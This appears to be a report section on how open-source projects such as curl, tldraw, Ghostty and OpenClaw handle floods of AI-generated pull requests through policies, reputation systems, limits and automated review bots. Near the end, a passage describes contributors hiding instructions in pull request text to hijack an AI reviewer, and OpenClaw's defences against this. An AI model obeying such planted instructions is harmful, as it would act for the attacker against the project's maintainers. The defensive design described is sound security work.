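One project with the last problem is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Chiang (2026) recounts in a Chinese-language column, *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口*, that in January 2026 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was not worried about pull requests, because nobody had to look at one until it had passed all 200 of the project's automated jobs. By the autumn these checks were no longer enough. Stenberg (2026) reported in his newsletter, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, a steep rise in AI-aided pull requests, with uneven quality and long generated explanations. He suspected that some contributors didn't understand what their agents had produced. The project responded by limiting each contributor to two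 open pull requests at a time.

Checking that contributors understand their changes addresses the weakness Stenberg described, but it has become harder. In messages that Afroz and colleagues collected from a mailing list for open-source mentors, one mentor wrote that a newcomer's code used to reveal what had confused them, and that AI now hides those gaps. The researchers suggest asking contributors why a change is needed and which alternatives failed. Someone who has worked on the problem can answer these questions quickly, but a person submitting 300 automated pull requests would have to answer them 300 times. An agent could answer them all, though, and the researchers leave open how soon agents will pass such checks.

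### Written AI policies

In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found that 245, or about 12%, had a policy on contributors' use of AI. Of 92 separate AI policy files they tracked in a larger set of repositories, 84 dated from 2026.

The researchers added 36 well-known projects and organisations, bringing the total to 281 policies. Of these, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code and 14.9% forbade it. Permission usually came with conditions. About two-thirds of the policies required close human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the change and being able to explain it, and 48.8% required contributors to disclose AI use.

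Although 63% of survey respondents were likely to require disclosure, at most 137 of the 2,000 popular repositories, or 7%, had a written rule requiring it. The search may have missed rules that projects keep on other websites, and some respondents may have been planning rules they had not yet written. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to use the survey to predict how many projects will require disclosure.

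Projects' rules on AI contributions vary widely. Zig, a programming language, bans AI-generated code and prose. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to name the AI tool they used and to understand all the code. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) reports that ClickHouse, a database, doesn't require disclosure because it regards AI as a normal tool. OpenClaw is also permissive, calling AI pull requests "first-class citizens", though it asks contributors to be open about them.

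Several other projects that allow AI-assisted code ban unsupervised agents and give OpenClaw as their example. The maintainers of llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, use a file to tell such agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. This works only if the agent reads the file and obeys it.

Estimates of how many policies ban AI depend on how researchers found them:

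| Source | Policies | Share that ban AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Open Source Says No | 221 | 11% |
| Hora and colleagues | 281 | 15% |
| Robles and German | 209 | 20% |
| Yang and colleagues | 67 | 21% |

The row for Open Source Says No, an online catalogue, uses Chiang's count for 20 November 2026. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) started with popular repositories and followed links from their policies to others, which tends to lead to the projects that people argue about. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) combined Hora and Robbes's earlier data with a list collected by volunteers, and 36% of the projects on that list banned AI. The samples overlap, and none represents open source in general, where most projects probably have no policy.

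It is also too early to say whether projects are becoming more permissive. Hora and Robbes found that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI, compared with 83.3% in the later study. But the later study also looked for policies in instruction files for coding agents, and a project that writes such files is likely to be friendly to AI. Individual projects have moved in both directions. NetBox, a tool for managing computer networks, dropped its ban. Meilisearch, a search engine, was listed in the later study as requiring disclosure, but by November Open Source Says No listed it as refusing all AI-generated content from outsiders.

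Robles and German also recorded why 42 projects had banned AI. The burden on maintainers was a reason for 81% of them, code quality for 79% and copyright for 57%. Copyright is a concern because a model may reproduce code that the project has no right to use, and that risk would remain even if every submission were excellent.

Many projects are stricter about AI use in what contributors write to maintainers than in their code. In Hora and colleagues' data, 27.8% of policies forbade AI in comments and discussion, nearly twice the share that forbade it in code. NumPy and SciPy, two scientific libraries, accept AI-written code that contributors disclose, but they don't accept AI-written bug reports. Robles and German explain that tests can catch some bad code, whereas an invented bug looks real until somebody has spent time trying to reproduce it.

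Disclosure rules rely on the honesty of the people they are meant to catch. Raskin and colleagues found few disclosures of AI use in the slop pull requests they read. Some of the projects did not require disclosure, but careless contributors are also unlikely to have read the rules. Disclosure probably helps most with careful contributors, because reviewers can use it to decide which parts to check more closely.

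### The case for closing to outside code

A few projects have stopped accepting code from outsiders. In January 2026 Steve Ruiz announced that tldraw, a drawing tool for websites, would automatically close pull requests from outside its team. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) doubted that outsiders' code was worth having now that code was easy to write. He did not object to AI-written code, which his team writes and tldraw had already accepted from others.

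Suppose a change would take a maintainer two hours to write, a review takes ten minutes, and one pull request in five is good. The maintainer spends 50 minutes on reviews for each good change and still saves 70 minutes. If an agent cuts the writing time to five minutes, reviewing outsiders' work takes more time than it saves, even when every pull request is good. These numbers are illustrative, and they make Ruiz's case look stronger than it is because they leave out the time a maintainer spends checking their own agent's work. But a maintainer who knows the code can give the agent better instructions and spot its mistakes sooner.

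Ruiz had seen the filter fail at tldraw. The bad pull requests looked good and passed the project's tests, and the team had begun to merge some before he noticed that their authors ignored the project's template and had sent dozens of others across GitHub. He had partly caused some of the strangest ones himself. He used an AI command to turn hasty notes into polished issues, and it sometimes invented a bug or a poor solution. Other people's agents then treated these issues as accurate and submitted fixes for them. Labelling his machine-written issues as unchecked might have prevented those pull requests, but not the others.

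He called the closure temporary, until GitHub gave maintainers better controls over who could contribute. In February, GitHub added an option to limit pull requests to a project's collaborators, which makes closing easier but doesn't help maintainers identify good outside contributors. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) still listed tldraw among the closed projects in September. People can still report bugs and request features, and tldraw's *Contributing* page invites them to link to example code in their own copy of the project.

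Flue, a framework for building agents, has a softer version of the same rule. It closes every outside pull request but turns it into an issue or a discussion, which keeps the idea but not the code. This is close to Steinberger's habit of rewriting pull requests.

Full closure is still rare. Hora and colleagues found three cases among their 281 policies, though a project can change the setting on GitHub without writing a policy about it.

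### curl's bug bounty

curl, often mentioned alongside tldraw, stopped paying for security reports but kept accepting pull requests. Since 2019, its bug bounty had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000. Chiang reports that more than 15% of submissions described real vulnerabilities in the early years, but fewer than 5% did from 2025. Stenberg ended the payments on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to invent flaws.

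In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop had stopped being a problem by the time curl returned in March to HackerOne, the reporting service it had left. When someone asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Better AI tools were finding real flaws. Ending the bounty may also have put off people who were only after money, but the two changes came too close together to separate their effects.

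Curl's maintainers stayed busy even as the reports they received improved. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July, according to the Russian-language news item *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). In October, about ten reports a day were arriving. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) described reports made with AI as typically accurate, if wordy, and said the project could not responsibly ignore them. Two days earlier, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) had announced that people should report less serious flaws publicly so that others could help assess and fix them. He described the key maintainers as overloaded and the change as part of a "survival strategy".

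Low quality and a shortage of reviewers both held down OpenClaw's merge rate. At curl, the quality problem largely went away, but the shortage of reviewers remained. However, curl was handling security reports, which are harder to set aside than new features, so OpenClaw could ignore more of its queue.

### The cost to newcomers

A project that closes to strangers also shuts out people who might one day maintain it. Afroz and colleagues call this a "rigidity trap", because the project saves time immediately but the loss shows only years later, when the current maintainers leave and nobody has learned enough to replace them. They did not measure this loss, and could not have, since most of the closures are less than a year old. There is some evidence that newcomers are less easily discouraged than this argument assumes. At LiteLLM, people came back about as often after a rejection as after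 a merge, though that project was still open to them.

Openness also creates problems for newcomers. Craig McLuckie, a co-founder of the software company Stacklok, says in InfoQ's *AI "Vibe Coding" Threatens Open Source as Maintainers Face Crisis* that the "good first issue" label, which marks tasks for beginners, now attracts a flood of low-quality AI code within 24 hours. Beginners have to compete with agents that can finish these tasks in minutes.

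Robles and German found six projects that protect good first issues for newcomers, including the Firefox browser and LLVM, a set of tools for building programming languages. LLVM bans AI on these issues but allows it elsewhere. Zig's maintainers give a similar reason for banning AI completely. They spend time on weak first pull requests because the contributor may become a trusted one, and they think that time is wasted if an agent did the work. So a ban on AI can be an attempt to help beginners join a project, though it would have excluded the non-developers whom OpenClaw welcomed.

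Only 17 of the 209 projects that Robles and German studied (8%) had rules that explicitly distinguished newcomers from regulars. Most apply the same conditions to both, and newcomers are more likely to break rules about scope, evidence and prior discussion.

OpenClaw's maintainers became involved in different ways. Koc took up security work after Steinberger ignored him, Brad Groux wanted a plugin for Microsoft Teams, and Val Alexander started by answering questions in the community's voice chat. A project that refuses outside code could still have found Alexander, but would have found it harder to discover what Groux could build.

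## Contributor reputation and the comparison with email spam

Bathija expects projects to judge pull requests increasingly by who sent them, as email services do with messages. Sending either now takes almost no effort, so effort no longer limits the volume. According to him, the first responses to email spam were blocklists to manage the volume, filters, and records of each sender's behavior. He writes that whether an email arrives now depends on "who you are, and your sending history".

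### How email came to depend on the sender

Email servers began sharing blocklists in the late 1990s. A blocklist contains the internet addresses of servers that have sent spam, and a receiving server can check it before accepting a message. The check is quick and uses few resources, but spammers can move to new addresses, and it also blocks mail from honest people who use a listed server.

Content filters, which became common in the early 2000s, examine the message instead. A simple filter learns how often each word or phrase appears in spam and in wanted mail. If half of all mail is spam, and a phrase appears in 20% of spam but only 1% of wanted mail, a message with that phrase has about a 95% chance of being spam. The filter combines many clues like this. Spammers responded by misspelling words and padding their messages with ordinary text.

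Neither method proves who sent a message, because anyone can type a false address in the "from" line. Three standards now make such forgery harder. With SPF, the owner of a domain (such as example.org) publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature that the receiving server can check. DMARC lets the owner tell receiving servers what to do with messages that fail these checks.

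A spammer can still buy a domain and sign every message correctly. But once providers know which domain a message came from, they can keep a record of that domain's behaviour. Since 2024, for example, Gmail has told bulk senders to keep recipients' spam reports below 0.3% of messages.

Reputation filtering put small email senders at a disadvantage. A new mail server has no record, so large providers may delay its messages or put them in spam folders. A club that sends a few hundred emails a month may never send enough to earn a good record. Many small organisations gave up running their own servers and now send their mail through a large company. A first-time contributor to a project that filters by reputation is in a similar position to these small senders.

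### The ILOVEYOU worm

Bathija cites the ILOVEYOU worm as an example of cheap email going wrong, and says it infected 45 million computers in 24 hours in 2000. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. This one arrived as an email attachment. When the recipient opened it, the worm sent itself to everyone in their Microsoft Outlook address book.

Counts from the time are far lower than 45 million. Brock (2000), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a computer security team at Carnegie Mellon University, had received reports covering more than 420,000 internet hosts by 6 p.m. on the first day. Four days later, CERT/CC (2000) put the number of affected systems at more than 500,000. The true number was higher because many victims never reported to CERT/CC, but 45 million is ninety times the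 500,000 figure.

The 45 million figure probably began as an estimate of how many people received the email. NNBW's *Clues diverge in hunt for creator of 'Love Bug' e-mail virus*, a news report from the week of the outbreak, said that infected messages had reached 45 million email users. By 2020, Computer Weekly's *Revealed* described the worm as "reportedly infecting 45 million machines", and Bathija repeats this version. The difference matters because recipients had to open the attachment to infect their computers, and each infected computer could send many emails. The US Veterans Health Administration alone received seven million of them.

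The ILOVEYOU worm also differed from spam in that people sent it by accident. Recipients usually knew the sender, which made them more likely to open the attachment, and a filter based on sender reputation would have let it through for the same reason. The closest equivalent on GitHub would be an attacker who took over a trusted contributor's account and used it to submit malicious code.

The outbreak better illustrates how filters can fail. According to Brock, many US government agencies tried to block messages that mentioned ILOVEYOU. At least 14 versions of the worm appeared, and some had new subject lines that got past the filters. Some agencies also blocked their own warnings that named the worm. Of the 20 agencies that Brock's office contacted, seven avoided widespread infection, largely because they didn't use Outlook. This result fits Bathija's argument about the value of diversity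 better than his argument about reputation.

### How unwanted pull requests differ from spam

Bathija is right about the costs. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* made the same point in February 2026 with a different comparison. Every September, new students used to arrive on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and regular users taught them how to behave. In the 1990s, home internet access brought newcomers all year, and the regular users could not teach them all.

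This comparison fits most contributors better, because they are trying to help. GitHub said so in February and again in June, but it gave no count, and it has a reason to think well of people who use coding agents because it sells one. The slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected also support the claim, since most came from people who had sent only one, whereas spammers typically send many.

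People also accept many of the pull requests they receive, whereas they don't want spam. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month in January 2023 and more than 90 million by June 2026. Many of these came from teammates, so the increase is little evidence of how often people accept strangers' work.

Deleting spam loses nothing of value, but a bad pull request may point to a real bug. For this reason, Hugging Face saw some value even in wrong fixes. A project that blocks a stranger's code can still learn about some of these bugs by accepting their bug reports.

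Contributors' records are also much shorter than email senders'. A large provider may see thousands of messages a day from one domain, while most contributors have sent a project only a few pull requests. On OpenClaw, the merge rate was 18.6% for the 5+ group and 8.2% for first-timers. The chance of five pull requests in a row going unmerged is 36% at the higher rate and 65% at the lower one, so even that record is weak evidence of which group a contributor's work resembles.

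The failures may not reflect badly on the contributor either, since good pull requests can also go unmerged. Gmail's 0.3% limit, by contrast, is based on messages that recipients complained about. It would be wrong to treat the people in OpenClaw's 5+ group as spammers because most of their pull requests failed.

### What a strict reputation filter would have cost OpenClaw

Bathija's merge rates allow a rough estimate of what OpenClaw would have lost by admitting only people in the 5+ group. That group supplied at most about 11% of pull requests, assuming that he averaged over pull requests and not over people. For every 10,000 pull requests:

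| | Admit everyone | Admit only the 5+ group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests to review | 10,000 | up to 1,058 |
| Merged | 930 | up to 197 |
| Not merged | 9,070 | up to 861 |

The filter would remove nearly 90% of the reviewing, but it would lose at least 733 of the 930 merged changes, or about 79%. More than 80% of the remaining pull requests would still go unmerged. Even a filter that blocked only first-time contributors would lose at least 42% of merged changes.

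Reputation looks more useful for deciding what to read first. Maintainers with time for only 1,058 pull requests could expect to merge about 98 if they chose at random, and up to twice as many if they started with the 5+ group. The true advantage may be smaller if first-timers' merge rate is low partly because nobody read their work. A project could test this by reviewing a random sample of first-timers' pull requests as carefully as everyone else's.

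### Vouch and Ghostty

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, took a different approach to reputation. Bathija reports that Hashimoto had to limit AI-generated contributions because so many poor ones were coming in, and that he released a trust system called Vouch a week later. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, linked to it on 7 February. Hashimoto, writing as mitchellh (2026) in *Vouch*, explained that for over 20 years the effort of understanding a project and writing a change had kept out enough poor contributions. AI had removed this barrier, so he wanted people a project already trusted to vouch for others.

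Vouch keeps its list in a text file with one username per line. A minus sign in front of a name means the project has denounced that person, and a maintainer can add the reason. When someone opens a pull request, an automated check looks up their name. It lets through bots, people with write access to the project and anyone with a vouch, and it can close everyone else's pull requests. A maintainer can vouch for someone by writing "vouch" in a comment on that person's issue, and Vouch updates the file.

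A project can instead let strangers submit pull requests and close only those from people it has denounced. This is kinder to newcomers, but it has the same weakness as an email blocklist, because a denounced person can come back with a new account. Requiring a vouch prevents that by treating new accounts as untrusted, including those of honest newcomers.

Bathija calls Vouch the open-source equivalent of a sender reputation score, but Vouch doesn't calculate a score. Each project decides what earns a vouch, which could be a well-written bug report or a helpful discussion. A newcomer can therefore earn one before having any changes merged. GitHub reported in February that Ghostty was moving to invitation-only contributions and wanted people to discuss a change before sending code.

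A project can also use other projects' lists, so that someone who has earned trust in one does not have to start again in another. But a project that accepts vouches from ten others will admit anyone the least careful of them has approved. If projects also share denunciations, one unfair decision could shut a person out of projects they have never contacted.

*Show HN* presents a tool, built by the programmer rosslazer, that is closer to Bathija's reputation score. It collects the Vouch files it can find on GitHub and calculates a score for each person, giving more weight to vouches from projects with more stars. But stars measure popularity, and the maintainers of a popular project may still vouch for people carelessly.

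There is little evidence of how well Vouch works. Bathija says it "was working well for Ghostty" but gives no figures. Ghostty's *1.4.0* (2026), the release notes for the version published on 27 October, counts 172 contributors over seven months. Many people could evidently still contribute, but without the number of newcomers or a figure from before Vouch, the count doesn't show whether the system kept good people out. Ghostty could learn more by reviewing a sample of the pull requests Vouch closed and counting how many were worth merging.

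Bathija mentions in the same sentence that Hashimoto decided to take Ghostty off GitHub. Outages were the reason, although the sentence could give the impression that it was slop. In *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub*, Hashimoto (2026) wrote on 28 April that he had spent a month marking each day on which a GitHub failure disrupted his work, and almost every day had a mark. On the day he wrote the post, an outage had stopped him from reviewing pull requests for about two hours. He planned to move gradually and leave a read-only copy on GitHub.

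The move did not happen quickly, and six months later Ghostty's release notes still linked to pull requests and security notices on GitHub. On 6 November, Hashimoto (2026) sent readers of *Libghostty 1.0* to the main GitHub repository for packaging instructions. *The federated code forge* (Anirudh, 2026) mentions a component Hashimoto built for Tangled, another code-hosting site, but that does not mean Ghostty is moving there. Vouch can work on any such site, but its ready-made checks are for GitHub, so Ghostty would need to adapt them after a move.

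Other projects may be slow to follow Ghostty, since measures that base trust on identity or endorsement were among the least popular in the survey by Afroz and colleagues.

### GitHub's limit on open pull requests

On 17 June 2026, GitHub began letting projects limit how many pull requests each person without write access can have open at once, which doesn't require maintainers to judge newcomers in advance. Anyone who reaches the limit must close one of their pull requests, or wait for the project to merge or close one, before opening another. Pull requests from a person's coding agent count towards their limit, but drafts don't. Maintainers can exempt trusted people by adding them to a bypass list, which doesn't give them write access.

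With a limit of five, the OpenClaw contributor who sent 106 pull requests in one day could have had only five open at a time. The limit would not affect a newcomer with one careful fix, so it is much less restrictive than a filter that admits only people with a track record. It also encourages contributors to choose their best work.

The limit applies to how many pull requests a person has open, not how many they send over time. If maintainers took six and a half hours to close each one, about the median for the slop that Raskin and colleagues studied, someone with a limit of five could still send about 18 a day. A program could send more by closing its own pull requests and opening new ones, or by using several accounts.

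The limit also does little when many people open pull requests. In the week in April that evalstate counted, 635 people opened them on OpenClaw. Even with a limit of two each, they could have had 1,270 open at once.

Maintainers GitHub quoted in its June article liked the limit. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, said it had made the team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, said enthusiastic users had been sending many nearly identical pull requests even before AI made the problem worse. Vincent Koc welcomed the limit on behalf of OpenClaw. GitHub chose these comments to promote the feature, and none of the three gave figures.

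GitHub then planned to let people exceed the limit automatically if they had trust signals such as an earlier merged pull request in the same project, account age or membership of an organisation. This would save maintainers from updating the bypass list by hand and bring GitHub closer to the reputation system that Bathija predicts. People without these signals could still contribute up to the limit, so they would lose much less than under a strict filter.

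In June GitHub was also developing limits on issues and considering ways to catch people who send pull requests to hundreds of projects. A per-project limit can't stop them, because they may send each project only one pull request.

### Faking a good record

When a contributor's record brings privileges, people have a reason to fake it. Koc told GitHub that people copied others' pull requests to earn OpenClaw's merge badges and look more trustworthy to maintainers. The team then had to work out which pull request was the original. Steinberger also described a company that used an automated pull request to promote its product. Neither said how many people did such things or how often they succeeded.

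Bathija's 5+ group would be even easier to join than the group of badge holders, because he seems to have counted opened pull requests, whether or not the project merged them. The contributor who sent 106 in a day could have reached six in about 15 seconds by sending them three seconds apart.

Merged pull requests are harder to get, but GitHub's proposed signal requires only one. If each of an agent's pull requests had the same 8.2% chance of being merged as a first-time contributor's at OpenClaw, the agent would have a 92% chance of getting at least one merged in 30 attempts. A limit on open pull requests would slow the agent down but not stop it. Because a single merged pull request might only correct a spelling mistake, maintainers could reduce the risk by asking for several substantial changes, but this would also make honest newcomers wait longer.

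In the best-known case of someone building trust for a harmful purpose, an account called Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. There is no sign that this was automated. In early 2024 the account added a hidden backdoor that would let an attacker get into other people's computers. A programmer discovered it after noticing that logins had become slightly slower.

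With coding agents, this kind of patience could take much less effort, because one person could have them make small, useful repairs to many projects for years. Each project's maintainers would see a genuine record of good work, but they couldn't tell from it what the person planned to do with their trust. The people who copied pull requests for OpenClaw's badges were easier to catch, because the originals were public and had earlier dates.

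## How OpenClaw managed the volume after the surge

Two bots now sort OpenClaw's incoming pull requests before a maintainer decides what to merge. Barnacle applies fixed rules without AI. ClawSweeper uses an AI agent to read each change and can close a pull request on certain grounds. OpenClaw's *Pull request review flow* describes a good result from ClawSweeper as supporting evidence for maintainers, who still make the decision.

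### Barnacle's rules

Barnacle looks for problems that a simple program can detect. It may label, comment on or close a pull request that has a nearly empty description, no evidence that the change works, or many unrelated edits. It may do the same with features that belong on ClawHub, and with changes consisting only of documentation, tests, refactoring or build settings, unless the author links to a sign that a maintainer wanted them. The bot never runs the contributor's code, so malicious code in a pull request can't attack the project through it.

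Barnacle also acts when an author has more than 20 open pull requests. OpenClaw's *CI*, the edit that introduced this rule, set the limit at ten. The bot closed any pull requests above that limit and left a note inviting the author to resubmit after clearing some of their queue. Like GitHub's own limit, the rule restrains the most prolific contributors but doesn't help maintainers choose among an author's first 20 pull requests.

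### ClawSweeper's review

New pull requests then join ClawSweeper's queue. Before a change reaches any AI model, a scanner checks it for passwords and keys, and the review stops if the scanner finds one that works. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then has up to ten minutes to read the change, compare it with the existing code and look at related issues and pull requests. ClawSweeper posts the findings in a single comment, which it edits after later reviews so that the discussion doesn't fill up with old reviews.

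The comment includes "rank-up moves" (steps that would improve the pull request's rating) and advice on what proof to add. The author makes the changes, then writes a command to request another review. OpenClaw asks people not to repeat the command before changing anything, because each request lengthens the queue.

A contributor can try to manipulate an AI reviewer by hiding instructions in the text of a pull request. According to the November version of its public guide, OpenClaw's bot *clawsweeper* is designed on the assumption that an attacker may have written any of this text. The reviewing agent therefore has no permission to comment, close or merge. It can read only a short list of websites, and a separate, conventional program carries out any closure it proposes.

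That program first checks that the pull request has not changed since the review, that no label protects it, and that the reason is on a permitted list. These checks would stop a hijacked agent from taking arbitrary actions, but might not catch one that wrongly reported a permitted reason.

### Proof and prompt histories

OpenClaw asks contributors for proof that a change works in the real program. They can supply test results, screenshots, recordings or logs, and visual changes should include before-and-after pictures. ClawSweeper can examine this evidence, and it turns videos into sheets of still images for the agent. It marks proof as insufficient if the contributor tested the change only against a mock, a simplified stand-in for part of the software.

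Sharing prompt histories is voluntary. In its spring contribution guide, OpenClaw asked people to mark AI-assisted work, state how much they had tested it, confirm that they understood the code and include prompts or session logs "if possible". Steinberger values these transcripts highly, but the later description of the review process does not list them among its examples of useful evidence. The transcripts can also reveal private information, which contributors must remove themselves.

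The spring guide also asked contributors with access to Codex to run its review on their own computers and address the findings before submitting a change. ClawSweeper now has a local version for the same purpose. Contributors therefore do some of the reviewing work, although the project still runs its own review afterwards.

### What can close a pull request

A contributor can lose a pull request at several points without a maintainer reading it:

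| Reason | Tool | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| The author has more than 20 open pull requests | Barnacle | None |
| The change exceeds 50,000 lines | ClawSweeper | None |
| The main code already includes the change | ClawSweeper | None |
| Another pull request duplicates or replaces it | ClawSweeper | None |
| Most of the edits are unrelated or impossible to merge | ClawSweeper | None |
| An outsider's low-rated change lacks the requested proof | ClawSweeper | 14 idle days |
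| An outsider has abandoned it | ClawSweeper | 30 days |
| Nobody has worked on it, and no maintainer has taken it on | A separate timer | 14 idle days, then 7 more |

Remote OpenClaw's *How ClawSweeper Closes OpenClaw Issues Without Closing the Wrong Things* lists the five reasons for closure allowed at launch: work already done, bugs that the agent could not reproduce, features for ClawHub, incoherent requests, and old issues with too little information. By November there were ten reasons, including duplicates, missing proof and abandonment. The project had also written rules, switched off by default, for closing sound feature proposals that no maintainer had said they wanted.

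Some safeguards protect contributors. ClawSweeper will not close a pull request as a duplicate if the one replacing it has been rejected, lacks proof or cannot be merged cleanly. This should prevent the project from discarding a good fix in favour of one that later stalls. Maintainers can also exempt a large change from the size limit.

ClawSweeper can close a maintainer's pull request only if it verifies that the main code already does what the change was meant to do. The rules on missing proof and abandonment apply only to outsiders' pull requests.

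The oldest of Kip's waiting pull requests dated from about the second week of July, judging by its number. The timer may have missed some pull requests, or people may have kept resetting it.

### Clearing the backlog

On 17 April, OpenClaw's GitHub page showed more than 5,000 open issues and more than 5,000 open pull requests (OpenClaw, 2026). ClawSweeper started work on this backlog soon afterwards. According to BestHub, it ran up to 50 copies of Codex at once and closed about 4,000 issues in one day, and GitHub's and OpenAI's usage limits kept it from going faster.

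OpenClaw closed these issues at a rate of one every 22 seconds, so maintainers can't have checked them individually. Closing old bug reports tidies the project's records, but it doesn't reduce the amount of code to review.

The project's dashboard listed 6,756 open issues and pull requests for the main repository on 1 May. At that spring's average rate, about 10,000 new items would have arrived in the two weeks after 17 April. For the open count to fall from more than 10,000 to 6,756 despite these arrivals, people and bots must have closed or merged over 13,000 items. The dashboard may leave out some maintainers' items, but its archive of 15,569 closed records fits this estimate.

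ClawSweeper was much less successful at repairing items than at closing them. Its repair function tried to fix and merge groups of related items. By 1 May, it had completed 23 merges and 30 closures, but 535 other attempts (91% of the total) had been blocked or skipped. Safeguards may have stopped many of these as intended, since one common message was that the task did not have permission to merge. By November, OpenClaw had retired the commands for repairs and automatic merges. Clownfish, a related tool listed by ecosyste.ms (2026), was also meant to resolve groups of issues in bulk.

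OpenClaw has not published an error rate for closures. Even if 99% of the 4,000 closures were right, 40 valid reports would have been closed in a single day. The dashboard's list of recent reviews shows one proposed closure, about a longer time limit for generating images, that the safeguards rejected as invalid. The other 14 items in the list stayed open, so by then ClawSweeper was not closing most of what it reviewed.

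Counting reopened items could reveal some mistakes, but it would miss contributors who gave up, and newcomers may be the least likely to argue with a bot.

### The cost of reviewing everything

By May, ClawSweeper was running about twice as many agents. Manton Reece quoted a post in which Steinberger said the project constantly ran about 100 copies of Codex to review every pull request and issue. Steinberger saw OpenClaw as a way to find out how people would build software "if tokens don't matter".

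They matter to most projects, and there are signs that they came to matter to OpenClaw. In November its settings allowed 128 agents across all tasks and set a target of about 220 reviews an hour, though urgent work could exceed that. At 220 an hour, ClawSweeper could review February's 3,400 weekly pull requests in under 16 hours. The guide also instructed maintainers' agents not to request reviews automatically.

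The project has not said what this costs. At the one dollar a review that Greptile charges for its basic service, 220 reviews an hour would cost about $5,300 a day, or $1.9 million a year. OpenClaw runs its own system and probably pays a different price, so this estimate only indicates the scale. The foundation's major donors include OpenAI, which makes Codex. A volunteer project without such a donor could copy ClawSweeper's public code but might not be able to afford running it this way.

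### Complaints about stability

Faults still reached users even though pull requests were processed faster. On 1 May, the dashboard's high-priority bugs included duplicate messages in a late-April version and, starting with the version before it, delays of 30 to 60 seconds or more on every reply. These were individual reports, which any widely used program will have.

Rudolph gives better evidence that the pace had become a problem. OpenClaw had published 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days, before it stopped for nearly seven weeks to prepare version 2.0. He wrote that the volume of work had outgrown both the software's foundations and its release process. The team spent some of the pause testing new installations and upgrades. Upgrades could still fail in the autumn, and Trendshift links to a November post by a user who had been unable to upgrade since an October release.

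### Merges in the autumn

OpenClaw merged 31,660 pull requests in the 61 days to 15 November, or about 3,630 a week, according to Trendshift. It had merged only slightly more, about 32,000 by Rudolph's figures, in its entire history up to 30 August.

The pace varied a good deal:

| Week | Pull requests merged |
|---|---:|
| 16–22 September | 3,904 |
| 4–10 October | 2,309 |
| 21–27 October | 5,522 |
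| 8–14 November | 2,241 |

OpenClaw's own pages do not give a weekly total to check these figures against. Version 2.0 had over 16,000 pull requests in about seven weeks, or roughly 2,300 a week. By that measure, the quieter weeks look normal for the project and the October peak looks exceptional.

The overall merge rate must also have risen far above 9.3%. GitHub's numbering of issues and pull requests had reached 100,000 on 4 July and at least 149,108, the number of Kip's merged repair, by 17 September. That is about 4,600 new issues and pull requests a week, or 32,000 in seven weeks. If the project merged 16,000 pull requests in the same period, the merge rate was at least about 50%, because some of the 32,000 were issues. Even if 5,000 of the merges came from an older backlog, the project would have merged at least a third of the new pull requests.

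The rise in the merge rate could mean that automated review had eased the bottleneck. ClawSweeper can explain a change, find faults and ask for missing proof before a maintainer spends time on it. But the merge rate would also rise if maintainers and their agents started opening many more pull requests, since they can merge their own work.

### How much of the work came from insiders

The maintainers' daily reports show how much code a few people could produce in May. They cover all of the project's repositories:

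| | 11 May | 23 May | 25 May |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pull requests opened | 131 | 106 | 242 |
| Pull requests merged | 146 | 87 | 176 |
| Commits | 737 | 259 | 373 |
| Steinberger's commits | 387 | 162 | 240 |

On 11 May, Steinberger and Gideon Adegbesan, who works for the foundation, made 689 of the 737 commits, or 93%. Steinberger made 387 of them, an average of one every four minutes over the whole day, which is hard to imagine without agents. *OpenClaw Maintainer Activity* listed 45 people with special access to the project, including employees of OpenAI, Microsoft, Tencent and Nvidia, but only 16 of them were active on 23 May.

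At least 128 of the 146 merges on 11 May appeared under maintainers' names, but the report doesn't separate their own changes from those they merged for other people. Steinberger had 77 pull request events, 70 of them merges, so he opened at most seven pull requests that day. Most of what he merged was therefore either other people's work or pull requests he had opened earlier.

By late August, the project also had more than 80,000 commits, according to GitHub, but only about 32,000 merged pull requests. Some pull requests contain several commits, but maintainers probably put much of their work straight into the main code without opening a pull request.

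This had changed by the autumn. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* counts 1,245 pull requests and just six direct commits. Insiders now used pull requests for work that would once have appeared only as commits, so part of the rise in merges reflects a change in how maintainers submitted their work. That part of the rise did not require more work or faster review.

The release notes for version 2.0, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, support this. They class 6,364 of the 17,675 pull requests and commits analysed, or 36%, as mainly affecting the people who build the software. Most of these were tests, refactors and work on release tooling, which Barnacle discourages outsiders from sending uninvited, so insiders probably wrote most of the 6,364.

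The number of contributors also makes it likely that insiders and their agents supplied well over half of the 16,000 merged pull requests in version 2.0. The release had 933 contributors. If 45 were maintainers, the other 888 would have needed to average nine merged pull requests each to supply even half. But more than 60% of the 933 were contributing for the first time, and most people who contribute to a project do so once or twice.

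ClawSweeper did little to get that work merged. Until 15 October, it didn't automatically review maintainers' pull requests, though maintainers could request a review. The project was already merging 3,904 pull requests a week in September, and the October rise began on the 12th, three days before the rule changed.

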